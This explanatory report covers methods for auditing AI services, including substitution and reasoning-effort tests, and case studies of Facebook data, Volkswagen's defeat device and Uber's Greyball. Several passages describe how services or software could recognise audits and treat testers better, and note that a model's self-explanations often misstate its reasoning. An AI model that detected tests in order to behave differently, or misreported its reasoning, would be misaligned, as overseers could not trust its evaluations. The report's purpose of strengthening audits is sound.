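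*API-TAIL*, from the firm TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on the tendency of such settings to shift all the answers together. But if a company secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, most answers stay normal and a few stand out. The auditor calculates how improbable each answer is under her copy of the claimed model, in standard deviations from what is typical for that model. She then finds the single temperature at which these scores balance around zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

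If genuine scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed 3. Among 200 answers with 10% substitution, usually none of the 180 genuine answers would score above 3. If a quarter of the 20 substituted answers did, there would be five. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution so neatly, so the researchers ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the threshold using the one that produced the most false alarms.

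Tests of the method used real answers from commercial services, mixed with answers from other models to simulate substitution. The table gives the chance of detection with 200 requests for some of the mixtures.

| Claimed model and type of request | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 76% | 100% | 100% |
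| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | Previous Qwen release, from another company | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | Previous Qwen release, from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | Previous Qwen release, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary use | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 95% | 100% | 100% |

At 10% substitution, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took at most about eight minutes on a graphics chip. When the researchers adapted model equality testing and the rank test to tolerate the same legitimate differences, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The inventors of those methods might have adapted them better.

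The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 ordinary services was 6.9%. The researchers examined ten others separately because those services compressed the model heavily, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. The Qwen developer's own service discouraged repetition, and it passed the audit only because the list of legitimate configurations included that setting. An auditor who left a common setting off the list could therefore accuse an honest company.

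How much a result proves depends on the suspected substitute. For the third row of the table, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.2% for every honest service, so a positive result at 10% substitution is at least 345 times as likely if the accusation is true. If the accusation initially had a 10% probability of being true, a positive result would raise that to about 97%, and a negative result would lower it to about 3%. For the fourth row, a negative result is almost no evidence against the accusation, although the substitute is nominally the same model.

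### Gateways that mix models

Customers who buy access through a gateway, a company that passes requests on to models from many developers, have to trust the gateway as well as the developer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

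In the IRIS method, an auditor asks the model for random numbers, coin tosses or short strings of digits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. The auditor collects samples from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on 179 features of the strings. She then runs a small pilot to estimate how many requests the audit will need, and fixes that number before sending anything to the suspect gateway so that she can't stop when the results happen to suit her.

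IRIS can also estimate how much traffic a gateway diverts. Suppose 5% of the genuine model's strings look suspicious, compared with 65% of the substitute's. If 23% of the gateway's strings look suspicious, the substitute is answering (23 − 5) / (65 − 5), or 30%, of the requests. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. Its estimates of the diverted share were within four percentage points. These figures cover pairs of models distinct enough to tell apart, and the estimates also require the auditor to have samples from the substitute the gateway actually uses.

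IRIS also detects much smaller differences. When the researchers compared companies that offered the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level software. A customer who paid for full precision may have reason to complain about quantisation. But a flag alone is weak evidence that a gateway has swapped the model, because two honest companies serving the same model would probably trigger one too.

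### Auditing reasoning effort

None of these methods is designed to check whether a customer got the reasoning effort she paid for. A service can run the right model at a lower effort. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, studied relays, which resell access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by lowering the effort if it charges a flat fee, or earn more by raising it if it charges by the token. An auditor can't rely on token counts or response times, because the relay can alter the counts and delay its replies.

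Their test, SWAP, compares the relay's answers at two levels of effort. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the level she paid for and once at a lower one. One puzzle, which a program can mark, asks for a winning move in Nim, a game in which players take stones from heaps. If the relay secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The paid level would then win seven times in a row, not counting ties, less than 1% of the time.

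SWAP lets the auditor stop as soon as she has enough evidence, which would invalidate an ordinary paired test. It treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Before each pair, she bets part of an imaginary sum of money on the paid answer, at even odds. If the relay is cheating, her money does not grow on average, however she bets, so her chance of ever reaching 20 times her starting sum is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop when she reaches that amount, with at most a 5% risk of certifying a relay that cheats.

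Certification took as few as 14 requests and cost as little as a tenth of a cent. On a relay that the researchers controlled, all of the honest services and 3.7% of the downgraded ones passed. Six of the seven commercial relays they audited failed for at least one model. Some had lowered the reasoning effort, and others had raised it on requests that asked for little or no reasoning.

A failure does not prove cheating, because cheating is SWAP's default assumption until the evidence contradicts it. An honest relay can pass only if extra reasoning improves the answers, and the researchers could certify only 20 of the 27 models they tried. For one model, the benefit of higher reasoning effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points across four dates. An audit would need roughly 14 times as many pairs at the bottom of that range as at the top. The relay results are more persuasive when the same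 model passes elsewhere on the same puzzles at about the same time.

A pass shows that the paid request got better treatment than the cheaper one, but not that it got the full amount. A relay that changed "max" to "medium" and left "low" alone might still pass. A company that reduced the number behind its "high" label, as OpenAI briefly did in July 2026, might also pass if "high" still beat the lower setting. The auditor can choose a comparison level just below the one she paid for, but the answers will then differ less and she will need more pairs.

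### Closed models have no reference copy

The best methods depend on a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can run their main commercial models independently. A customer of a gateway can compare the gateway with the developer's API, but if she suspects the developer, she can't use that API as the trusted copy.

She can still compare the service's current behavior with its past behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite two suitable methods. One tracks the probability that the service reports for a single token, if it reports any. The other uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model alters which one it picks. However, someone has to start recording before the suspected change, and the record can't show whether the model already differed from the advertised one when recording began.

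Developers could help by marking their output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes making each model's reasoning summaries slightly favour a secret set of words, so that an auditor with the key can check for the pattern. The company must cooperate in advance, and the check authenticates only the summary, which could come from a different model than the answer. Stronger guarantees would need cryptographic or hardware proof of which model ran.

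Even when a change is certain, it may not be a decline. In the heads-or-tails example, the two models clearly differed, but neither was better. GPT-4's switch to one-word answers in 2023 would have triggered any of these tests, and so would an improvement. Tests of the answers' distribution and benchmarks therefore work best together. A distribution test is cheap enough to run daily and can date a change, and a benchmark can then compare quality before and after it. With a closed model, benchmark scores from before the change must already exist, unless the company keeps the old version available.

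### Faults that short tests miss

Many of the confirmed faults in coding assistants were in the harness, and a test can detect them only if it reproduces the conditions that trigger them. The Claude Code bug that repeatedly erased the model's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Neither a tracker that works straight through its tasks nor 200 short prompts sent to the API would have triggered it.

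Anthropic also had trouble finding the bug, although it had the code and the logs. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product all missed it. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. An outsider could write a test that starts a session, leaves it idle for an hour and then continues, but she would first have to suspect that idle sessions were the problem.

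A company could also recognise a test and treat it better than ordinary traffic. It could easily spot a fixed list of 50 public problems arriving every day from the same account, or repeated requests for random digits or Nim moves. SWAP changes the numbers in each puzzle so that a relay can't store the answers, but the relay could still treat every Nim puzzle better than other requests. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic gave MarginLab special treatment, but MarginLab's tracker would be poorly suited to detecting it. Auditors can reduce the risk by using real users' questions, as the rank test does, and by sending them from many ordinary accounts at irregular times.

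## When is a company's own data good evidence?

An outsider needs hundreds of requests and some statistics to estimate whether a service has switched models. The company can look it up, because its servers can log which model answered each request. For many accusations, such records would be the best evidence. But company data have also misled people, by accident or by design.

### What only a company can measure

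Company data can cover every user. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (July 2026), a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin that included Meta employees measured what 231 million adult American Facebook accounts saw. The team counted posts from sources that Meta's outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a researcher who was not involved, reports the results in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). These posts made up 1.1% of what the median user saw. But among the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that came from pages and groups.

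Data from volunteers would show much less about the most exposed 2.5% of users than the company's own data would. The study that found Twitter boosting Elon Musk's posts had 806 participants, and a random sample of that size would include only about 20 people from that group.

Company records also contain settings that users can't see, such as the "Do Not Amplify" label on Twitter's staff screens. A company can run randomised experiments too. In the 2026 study, Meta spent three months removing most posts by the untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 users who had consented. The researchers found no measurable change in ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and trust in the media.

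Experiments like this generally need the platform's cooperation, which is rare (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). But Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs without X's help because X let users choose between two feeds, and another team used a browser extension to reorder the posts on people's screens. Neither method would work on a matchmaking formula or a fare calculation, because these run entirely on the company's servers.

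### The missing half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave academics access to Facebook data. Its main dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) explained that the American part covered only users whose activity revealed their political leanings, about half of the total, although Facebook had said the data covered all its users. Researchers had used the data for two years by then.

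Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University discovered an error in data Facebook had given researchers when he noticed that it did not match the company's own Widely Viewed Content Report, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Washington Post report that the error had affected an unknown number of academic papers.

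In their addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated one of those analyses with the corrected data. The share of December 2018 clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% in the flawed data to 7%. If the missing half of the population clicked as often as the other half, about 4% of its clicks must have gone to fake news. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably an honest mistake.

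Facebook had disclosed a limitation that distorted this figure more than the mistake did. The dataset included only web addresses that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and people are more likely to share fake news than other material when they see it. In a representative sample from the audience research company Nielsen, 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to fake news, so even the corrected dataset overstated the share almost threefold. The dataset's size didn't prevent this, because more data reduce random noise but can't make up for leaving out a particular kind of person or page.

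### Facebook during the 2020 election

Complete data can still come from an unusual period. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months from 24 September 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A reader could conclude that the algorithm normally protects people from falsehoods.

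In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Bagchi and colleagues estimated from the Social Science One dataset, which Facebook had corrected by then, that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views after the election.

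The untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed was 41% lower than that of the chronological feed, or 59 if the chronological feed's share is set at 100. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been 59/0.76, or 78, and the gap would have been 22%. But the drop began around 3 November, so it affected only about 51 of the 91 days. Allowing for that, the gap without the changes would have been roughly 32% instead of 41%.

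This estimate is uncertain, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the 24% understates the effect of the emergency changes. The finding about attitudes cannot be corrected in a similar way, because nobody compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary algorithm for the whole period.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta and its research partners also said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The editor of *Science*, which had published the paper, thought it needed no correction, but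 ran an editorial so that readers would know about the concerns. None of these replies contradicts the criticism that the result may not apply to Facebook in normal times.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside researchers as fully independent. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project for more than 500 hours, considered the work rigorous but called it "independence by permission" (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*). The researchers took no money from Meta and decided how to interpret the results, but they did not have the raw data on individual users, and Meta did not let them invent new kinds of feed to test.

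Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. After one paper had been accepted, an outside academic regretted not having data on who was connected to whom, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

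Although the academics registered their plans before the experiment, platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and outsiders still don't know exactly when Meta made most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. American regulators ran these tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a stationary car drive through a published sequence of speeds. When the car's driving matched that sequence, the software ran the engine in a low-emission mode. On the road, it switched to a mode that emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a Statement of Facts from the US Department of Justice.

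Outsiders found the difference by measuring emissions on real journeys. Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on five routes in California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). On the road, one car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. Both passed the official test in a state laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The third generally met the limit on the road, except on a hilly route.

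The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and compared their portable equipment with laboratory instruments. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions. Repeated runs of the official test differed by only a few thousandths of a gram per kilometre, so random variation could not explain the result. But the team had tested only three cars and drew no conclusions about others. It also had not established what caused the large effect or whether it was intentional.

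WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. The company learned of the results in March 2014, according to Work Truck. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that it initially denied using such software and admitted it only in September 2015. The scheme involved about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

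Internal records supplied the evidence of intent. Engineers had objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor approved it and told them, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays still during a dynamometer test. Two supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain how the software worked.

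Anyone who repeated the official test would have got the same clean result as Volkswagen. The road test exposed the deception because it measured the same gases in conditions the software classified as ordinary driving.

### Uber's Greyball tool

Uber used software that recognised officials who were investigating it. When Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014, city officials posed as passengers to gather evidence. One official booked four rides in half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. According to Willamette Week's *Portland Launches Investigation of Uber for Evading Regulators* (2017), the officials could tell that Uber was evading them but did not learn how for more than two years.

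Four current and former Uber employees eventually gave the explanation, along with documents, to The New York Times, which published it in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017). Uber watched for people who often opened its app near government offices. It checked whether their payment cards were linked to institutions such as police credit unions, and staff looked up the device numbers of cheap phones that officials might buy for a sting. If Uber decided a user was an official, it tagged the account with a code containing the word "Greyball". The app could then show that person cars that did not exist, or no cars.

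The city's investigation relied partly on Uber's own figures. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) says that Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and denying 29 ride requests over two weeks. Uber had not supplied everything the city asked for.

To check whether the evasion had continued after Uber got a permit in April 2015, Portland used evidence the app could not influence. Its inspectors had examined some drivers by booking rides and others by walking up to them in the airport waiting area. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, the drivers who came through the app should have had fewer violations. The two groups had similar failure rates, ages and lengths of service.

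This is fairly good evidence that Uber was not selecting drivers for inspectors, but drivers who wait at the airport may differ from those elsewhere, which could have hidden a small effect. The city also looked for patterns in passengers' complaints and found no sign of evasion, but it warned that "it is inherently difficult to prove a negative". The city imposed no fines, according to Fortune (2017).

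### When the average looks fine

Accurate data can also measure the wrong thing. The 2026 Facebook study found that the median user saw little untrustworthy content, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of it. On average, users in that group received about 13 times as much as other users. A user who complained that her feed was full of falsehoods could have been right, even though the typical user had no such problem.

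The study also counted a source as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it at least twice, so sources that nobody had checked counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. The 1.1% figure therefore measures exposure to sources caught at least twice, which is less than exposure to all falsehoods.

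The experiment had related limits. It removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and Meta's emergency measures were already reducing untrustworthy content for everyone. The researchers also found no effect on the heaviest consumers, but that estimate was less precise. A representative sample of 16,000 people would include only 400 from the most exposed 2.5%. With 200 of them in each group, an effect would have to be at least 0.28 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 0.04 for the full sample.

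Experiments on individuals also can't easily measure what a feed does to a whole society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of social media rest on assumptions that are easily violated, especially when studying society-wide effects. For example, even if an experiment changes a participant's feed, the politicians and journalists whose posts appear in it may still be writing for the ordinary algorithm.

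Companies usually measure success by whether people stay and how satisfied they are, as Activision did when it tested its matchmaking. Neither measures fairness. People may keep using an unfair service because their friends are there or the alternatives are worse. Average satisfaction can also rise even when a company treats some users badly. If a change raises satisfaction by 0.1 points for 99% of users and lowers it by 5 points for the other 1%, the average still rises by about 0.05. To test for unfairness, the company would have to compare similar users and look separately at those who did worst.

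### Why honest internal checks miss faults

A company may deny a real fault in good faith because its own checks missed it. Staff often use a different build from customers, perhaps a newer version or one with experimental features, so they may never encounter the fault. For this reason, OpenAI had employees switch to the public version when it investigated Codex.

Test suites are narrow, and a few extra trials by hand are unlikely to reveal a rare problem. Someone who ran 100 typical Codex sessions would have had at most a 22% chance of seeing the bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence.

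Privacy rules can prevent engineers from reading the sessions in which a fault occurred. When Anthropic explained its three bugs of 2025, it said its staff had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Such rules protect users, but a company can then hold a record of a fault that none of its engineers has read.

Overlapping changes make the pattern harder to see. Suppose a coding assistant completes 60% of tasks. An update raises this to 63% for everyone, but in the same week a bug lowers it by eight points for a quarter of users. The company sees the overall rate rise to 61%, even though the rate for affected users has dropped to 55%. Engineers could find the problem by comparing groups of users, for instance by software version or server, but making more comparisons would also produce more false alarms.

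### How to read a denial

A reader can judge a denial by asking which part of the accusation it denies, which users and dates it covers, what measure it relies on, and whether anyone else could repeat the analysis.

Companies sometimes concede most of an accusation while appearing to deny it. In its 2017 statement about Greyball, Uber said the program refused rides to people who violated its terms of service, including opponents who worked with officials on "secret 'stings'". Uber thus confirmed that people were refused rides and that the program was the cause, and disputed only whether its motive was improper.

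Uber later told Portland that it had not used Greyball there during or since the pilot programme of April 2015. That statement would be true even if Uber had used Greyball elsewhere or a different tool in Portland. The narrow wording isn't evidence that Uber did either, since Uber was answering questions about Greyball in Portland. Lyft made a much broader denial, saying it had never used any similar software or shown riders "different versions of our user interface". A broad denial is more informative because a single counterexample would disprove it. But taken literally, Lyft's would rule out even a routine A/B test of the app's design, so the company probably meant something narrower.

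What a company measures can make its denial sound stronger than it is. When Meta's election studies appeared in 2023, its executive Nick Clegg said they added to research showing little evidence that its platforms' key features "alone" cause harmful polarisation, but few critics claim that social media is the only cause. Meta's experiment also tested only the effect of switching off the algorithm for three months for people who already used it. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings, and *Science* also objected to his interpretation.

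Repeating an analysis is most useful when the second investigator can choose the method, as Volkswagen's success in the official test shows. For many denials, outsiders can't repeat even the company's method. The 2026 Facebook study depended on Meta's private data and on labels from its fact-checkers. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so the tested intervention "is no longer possible" there, according to the study.

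## What access does each kind of accusation need?

An outsider who wants to check a denial rarely needs everything the company has. Screenshots can expose a fake discount, but checking a claim that managers planned to deceive customers usually requires seeing what those managers wrote to each other. The table lists eight kinds of access, from what any user can see to what companies are most reluctant to show. An aggregate query is a question the company answers with totals, such as how many phones a feature slowed down in January.

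| Access | Effect | Cause | Scope | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outputs | Usually | Can rule some causes out | Only for the conditions tested | No |
| A user's own records | For that user | Occasionally | No | No |
| Pooled records from many users | For those who took part | Gives clues | Compares groups, but not the true share | No |
| Dated log of changes and experiments | Not on its own | Narrows it down by timing | Shows who was due to get each change | Shows that a change was deliberate |
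| Aggregate queries on internal data | If the company recorded it | Gives clues | Yes | No |
| Randomised experiments run for outsiders | Yes, on average | Yes, for the feature tested | For the groups included | No |
| Code, model weights and configuration | Predicts it | Shows the mechanism | Shows who qualifies, but not how many | Shows some choices, but not the reasons |
| Internal documents and testimony | If staff measured it | Often | Sometimes | Best evidence available |

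Deeper access doesn't replace shallower access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

### Matching access to the accusation

Outputs alone are usually enough to show an effect, because they are what the user experiences. The volunteers who compared Instacart prices needed nothing else. Overbilling is an exception. Some AI companies charge for reasoning that they do not display, and Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a false token count cannot be detected from the answer. If a model used 3,000 tokens and the company billed for 5,000, the customer would see the same text as if the bill were correct.

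Measuring how many users a fault affects requires data on the whole user base, which volunteers can't supply. Suppose a fault affects 10% of users, and 5% of the affected users donate their records, compared with 1% of the others. The fault will appear in 36% of the donated records. Researchers can still use the records to compare regions or software versions, but only the company can count everyone affected. A count of the phones that Apple's update slowed would have settled the argument over how many owners it affected.

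To establish a cause, an investigator needs to know what the company changed. A dated log is enough if the effect starts on the day of a single change. When several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code, a log is less helpful, but an experiment that varies one of them at random can separate their effects. Code can reveal a mechanism but may not predict the results. When X published the structure of its recommendation software, people could see that about half the posts in a feed came from accounts the user did not follow (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). But systems with the same structure can behave very differently, depending on the numbers they learn in training.

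Proving intent usually requires documents, because the same software can result from different motives. Around 2017, Facebook's feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", according to Cen and Alur. The configuration would have shown that somebody had chosen this number, but not that the company's data scientists later linked posts that drew angry reactions to misinformation. Facebook detected the problem in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur call the original effect unintended, but internal research can show when a company found out about an effect, and therefore whether it knowingly let the effect continue.

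Finding no incriminating documents proves less than finding some, because staff may have discussed the matter in person or, as at Volkswagen, been told to destroy the evidence.

### An invented accusation, from bottom to top

Suppose people claim that an AI assistant gives worse answers to free users at busy hours. The assistant and all the figures here are hypothetical.

Testers begin with the outputs, giving free and paid accounts the same kinds of checkable task at quiet and busy hours. Free accounts solve 70% of the tasks at quiet hours and 62% at busy ones, while paid accounts solve 80% and 79%. The free service may openly use a weaker model all day, so the relevant result is the growth in the gap from 10 points to 17. All four scores contribute noise, so the testers need about 1,230 runs in each of the four groups, or nearly 5,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point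 change in the gap.

One free user exports her chat history and finds that her answers get shorter in the afternoon, but she may just ask simpler questions then. When 2,000 free users pool their histories, they find that answers shorten at the same moment in New York and London, despite the five-hour time difference. This points to the company's servers rather than people's daily habits. The pooled histories can't show what share of free users is affected, because annoyed users were more likely to take part.

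The company's change log lists "adaptive effort for free accounts" on 3 March. An outside tracker's scores for free accounts fell that day. The company also released a new version of the app that day, so either change could have caused the drop.

In response to an aggregate query, the company reports that the assistant used low reasoning effort for 4% of free users' requests at quiet hours and 35% at busy ones. Over the month, 60% of free users received at least one low-effort answer. These totals show how widespread the change in effort was, but not how much it harmed the answers, since the software might use low effort only for easy questions.

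The company then agrees to an experiment. For two weeks, it exempts a random half of free accounts, including half of the testers', from the new rule. At busy hours, the exempt accounts solve 67% of the tasks and the others still solve 62%. The rule therefore explains about five points of the fall. Overloaded servers or chance might explain the rest.

The configuration contains the rule, which gives free accounts low effort whenever the servers are more than 85% busy. Access to the model's weights would not help, because the rule does not change the model.

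Finally, internal emails show that engineers proposed the rule to keep the service running at peak times. They knew from their tests that quality would fall, and a manager decided not to tell users. So the company deliberately reduced quality and kept this secret, but nothing in the emails suggests that it wanted to push people into paying. The secrecy is the unfair part, because a free user who knew about the rule could have saved a difficult question for a quiet hour.

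The company could have ended most of this dispute by confirming the rule when the testers published their results. The emails would then have been necessary only to find out why it had kept quiet.

### Do auditors need to see inside?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, will miss too much. They contrast this with white-box access to the model itself, including its weights and internal activity. They also want "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

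They give several reasons. An AI system has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so testing misses some rare failures. An auditor can't study the parts separately, so she can't tell, for instance, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that screens its answers. Her results depend on the questions she thinks to ask, and a company that knows those questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached its answer.

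Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. With outputs alone, an auditor can only try examples and look for signs of this. With white-box access, she can check whether a classifier can use the model's internal activity to tell users who said they were conservative from those who said they were liberal. If no classifier can, she has stronger evidence that the model isn't adapting its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

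Cen and Alur argue instead that auditors should have black-box access as a minimum, and that full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. The same training data or training method can produce models that behave differently, so studying them gives only indirect evidence about the finished system, while its outputs give direct evidence. An auditor can also reuse an output test after the company rebuilds its software, and the test reveals few of the company's secrets.

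One approach treats an audit as a statistical test with a legal presumption. For example, a court could presume that a system complies with the law until the evidence against it passes a threshold fixed in advance. In consumer disputes, a regulator could similarly require the company to explain any difference that clearly exceeds the noise floor. Since the company already holds the records, this would often be cheaper than giving outsiders access to them.

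The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with failures that could be serious even if rare, such as a hidden ability to help with a crime. Many consumer disputes are about whether one group regularly gets a worse price or result than another, which a large sample of outputs can measure. If a shop advertises a saving that does not exist, the customer has been misled whatever the reason. Cen and Alur also accept that outputs can't reveal intent. But they go too far when they describe black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a system can treat investigators differently from everyone else, as Volkswagen's software and Uber's Greyball tool did.

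Some faults can't be found by examining a model's weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an intermediate level of access, in which investigators have the serving logs, system prompts and configuration, but not the weights. This would have been the right level of access for investigating the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, because the weights would have revealed none of them.

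More evidence does not necessarily make an audit better, either. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tested reports on 60 cases that a language model helped to write. Adding evidence from inside a small model changed what the reports cited, but the paper warns that citing evidence does not make it valid. A control used internal evidence from the wrong case.

### Secure environments and noisy totals

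A company can let auditors examine sensitive material without letting them take it away. Auditors could work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Auditors could also develop an analysis on an imitation of the model and its data, and the company could then run it on the real model and data.

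On-site work takes a lot of staff time and travel, so it suits a serious investigation better than a daily check. It is routine in nuclear inspection and finance but uncommon in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access beyond outputs in AI as still highly limited. Auditors also need to know what records exist, and the academics on Meta's 2020 election project did not always know this.

Differential privacy lets a company publish totals without exposing individuals. The company adds random noise to each answer, so including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count of people, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε.

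With ε = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about 11% more likely because of one person's data, and the count is typically off by about 14. That error is trivial if 600,000 free users received low-effort answers, but it would hide a fault that affected 12 people. The privacy loss also adds up across questions. Ten such questions have a combined ε of 1, so the company has to limit how many it answers.

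Differential privacy is mature and needs little computing, so its main drawback is lost precision. It protects the people in the data but doesn't guarantee that the data are complete. Facebook used it for the Social Science One dataset, which was incomplete.

### Signed logs

A company could keep a change log and quietly rewrite it after an accusation. A signed log makes this detectable. The company turns each record into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one is left. If the company publishes that final fingerprint every day, any later change to a record will produce a mismatch. To check one record among 100,000, an auditor needs only about 17 other fingerprints.

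Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the overhead in a research prototype on an Apple desktop processor. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Giving each caller a signed receipt took about 0.14 milliseconds if the record could still be lost in a crash, and 16 milliseconds if the software waited until the record was safely stored. Waiting reduced the prototype's capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to 240, so a large service would need many such logs running in parallel.

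A signature shows who signed a record and that it has not changed since, but not that the record was true. The company could also leave an event out before sealing the log. It could show different logs to different people unless outside witnesses compare them. Receipts help with omissions because a user who has one can demand the matching record. *AEX* (2026) proposes similar signatures for AI services' responses but deliberately leaves open the harder question of which model ran.

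Signed logs would be particularly useful for recording changes. During the 2020 election, Meta could have published a daily fingerprint of its log without revealing what it was doing to the feed. If it had later released the entries, researchers could have checked when it made each emergency change.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is evidence of which software ran. Some processors can isolate a program in an encrypted area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can compare this fingerprint with the approved software's before sending a request.

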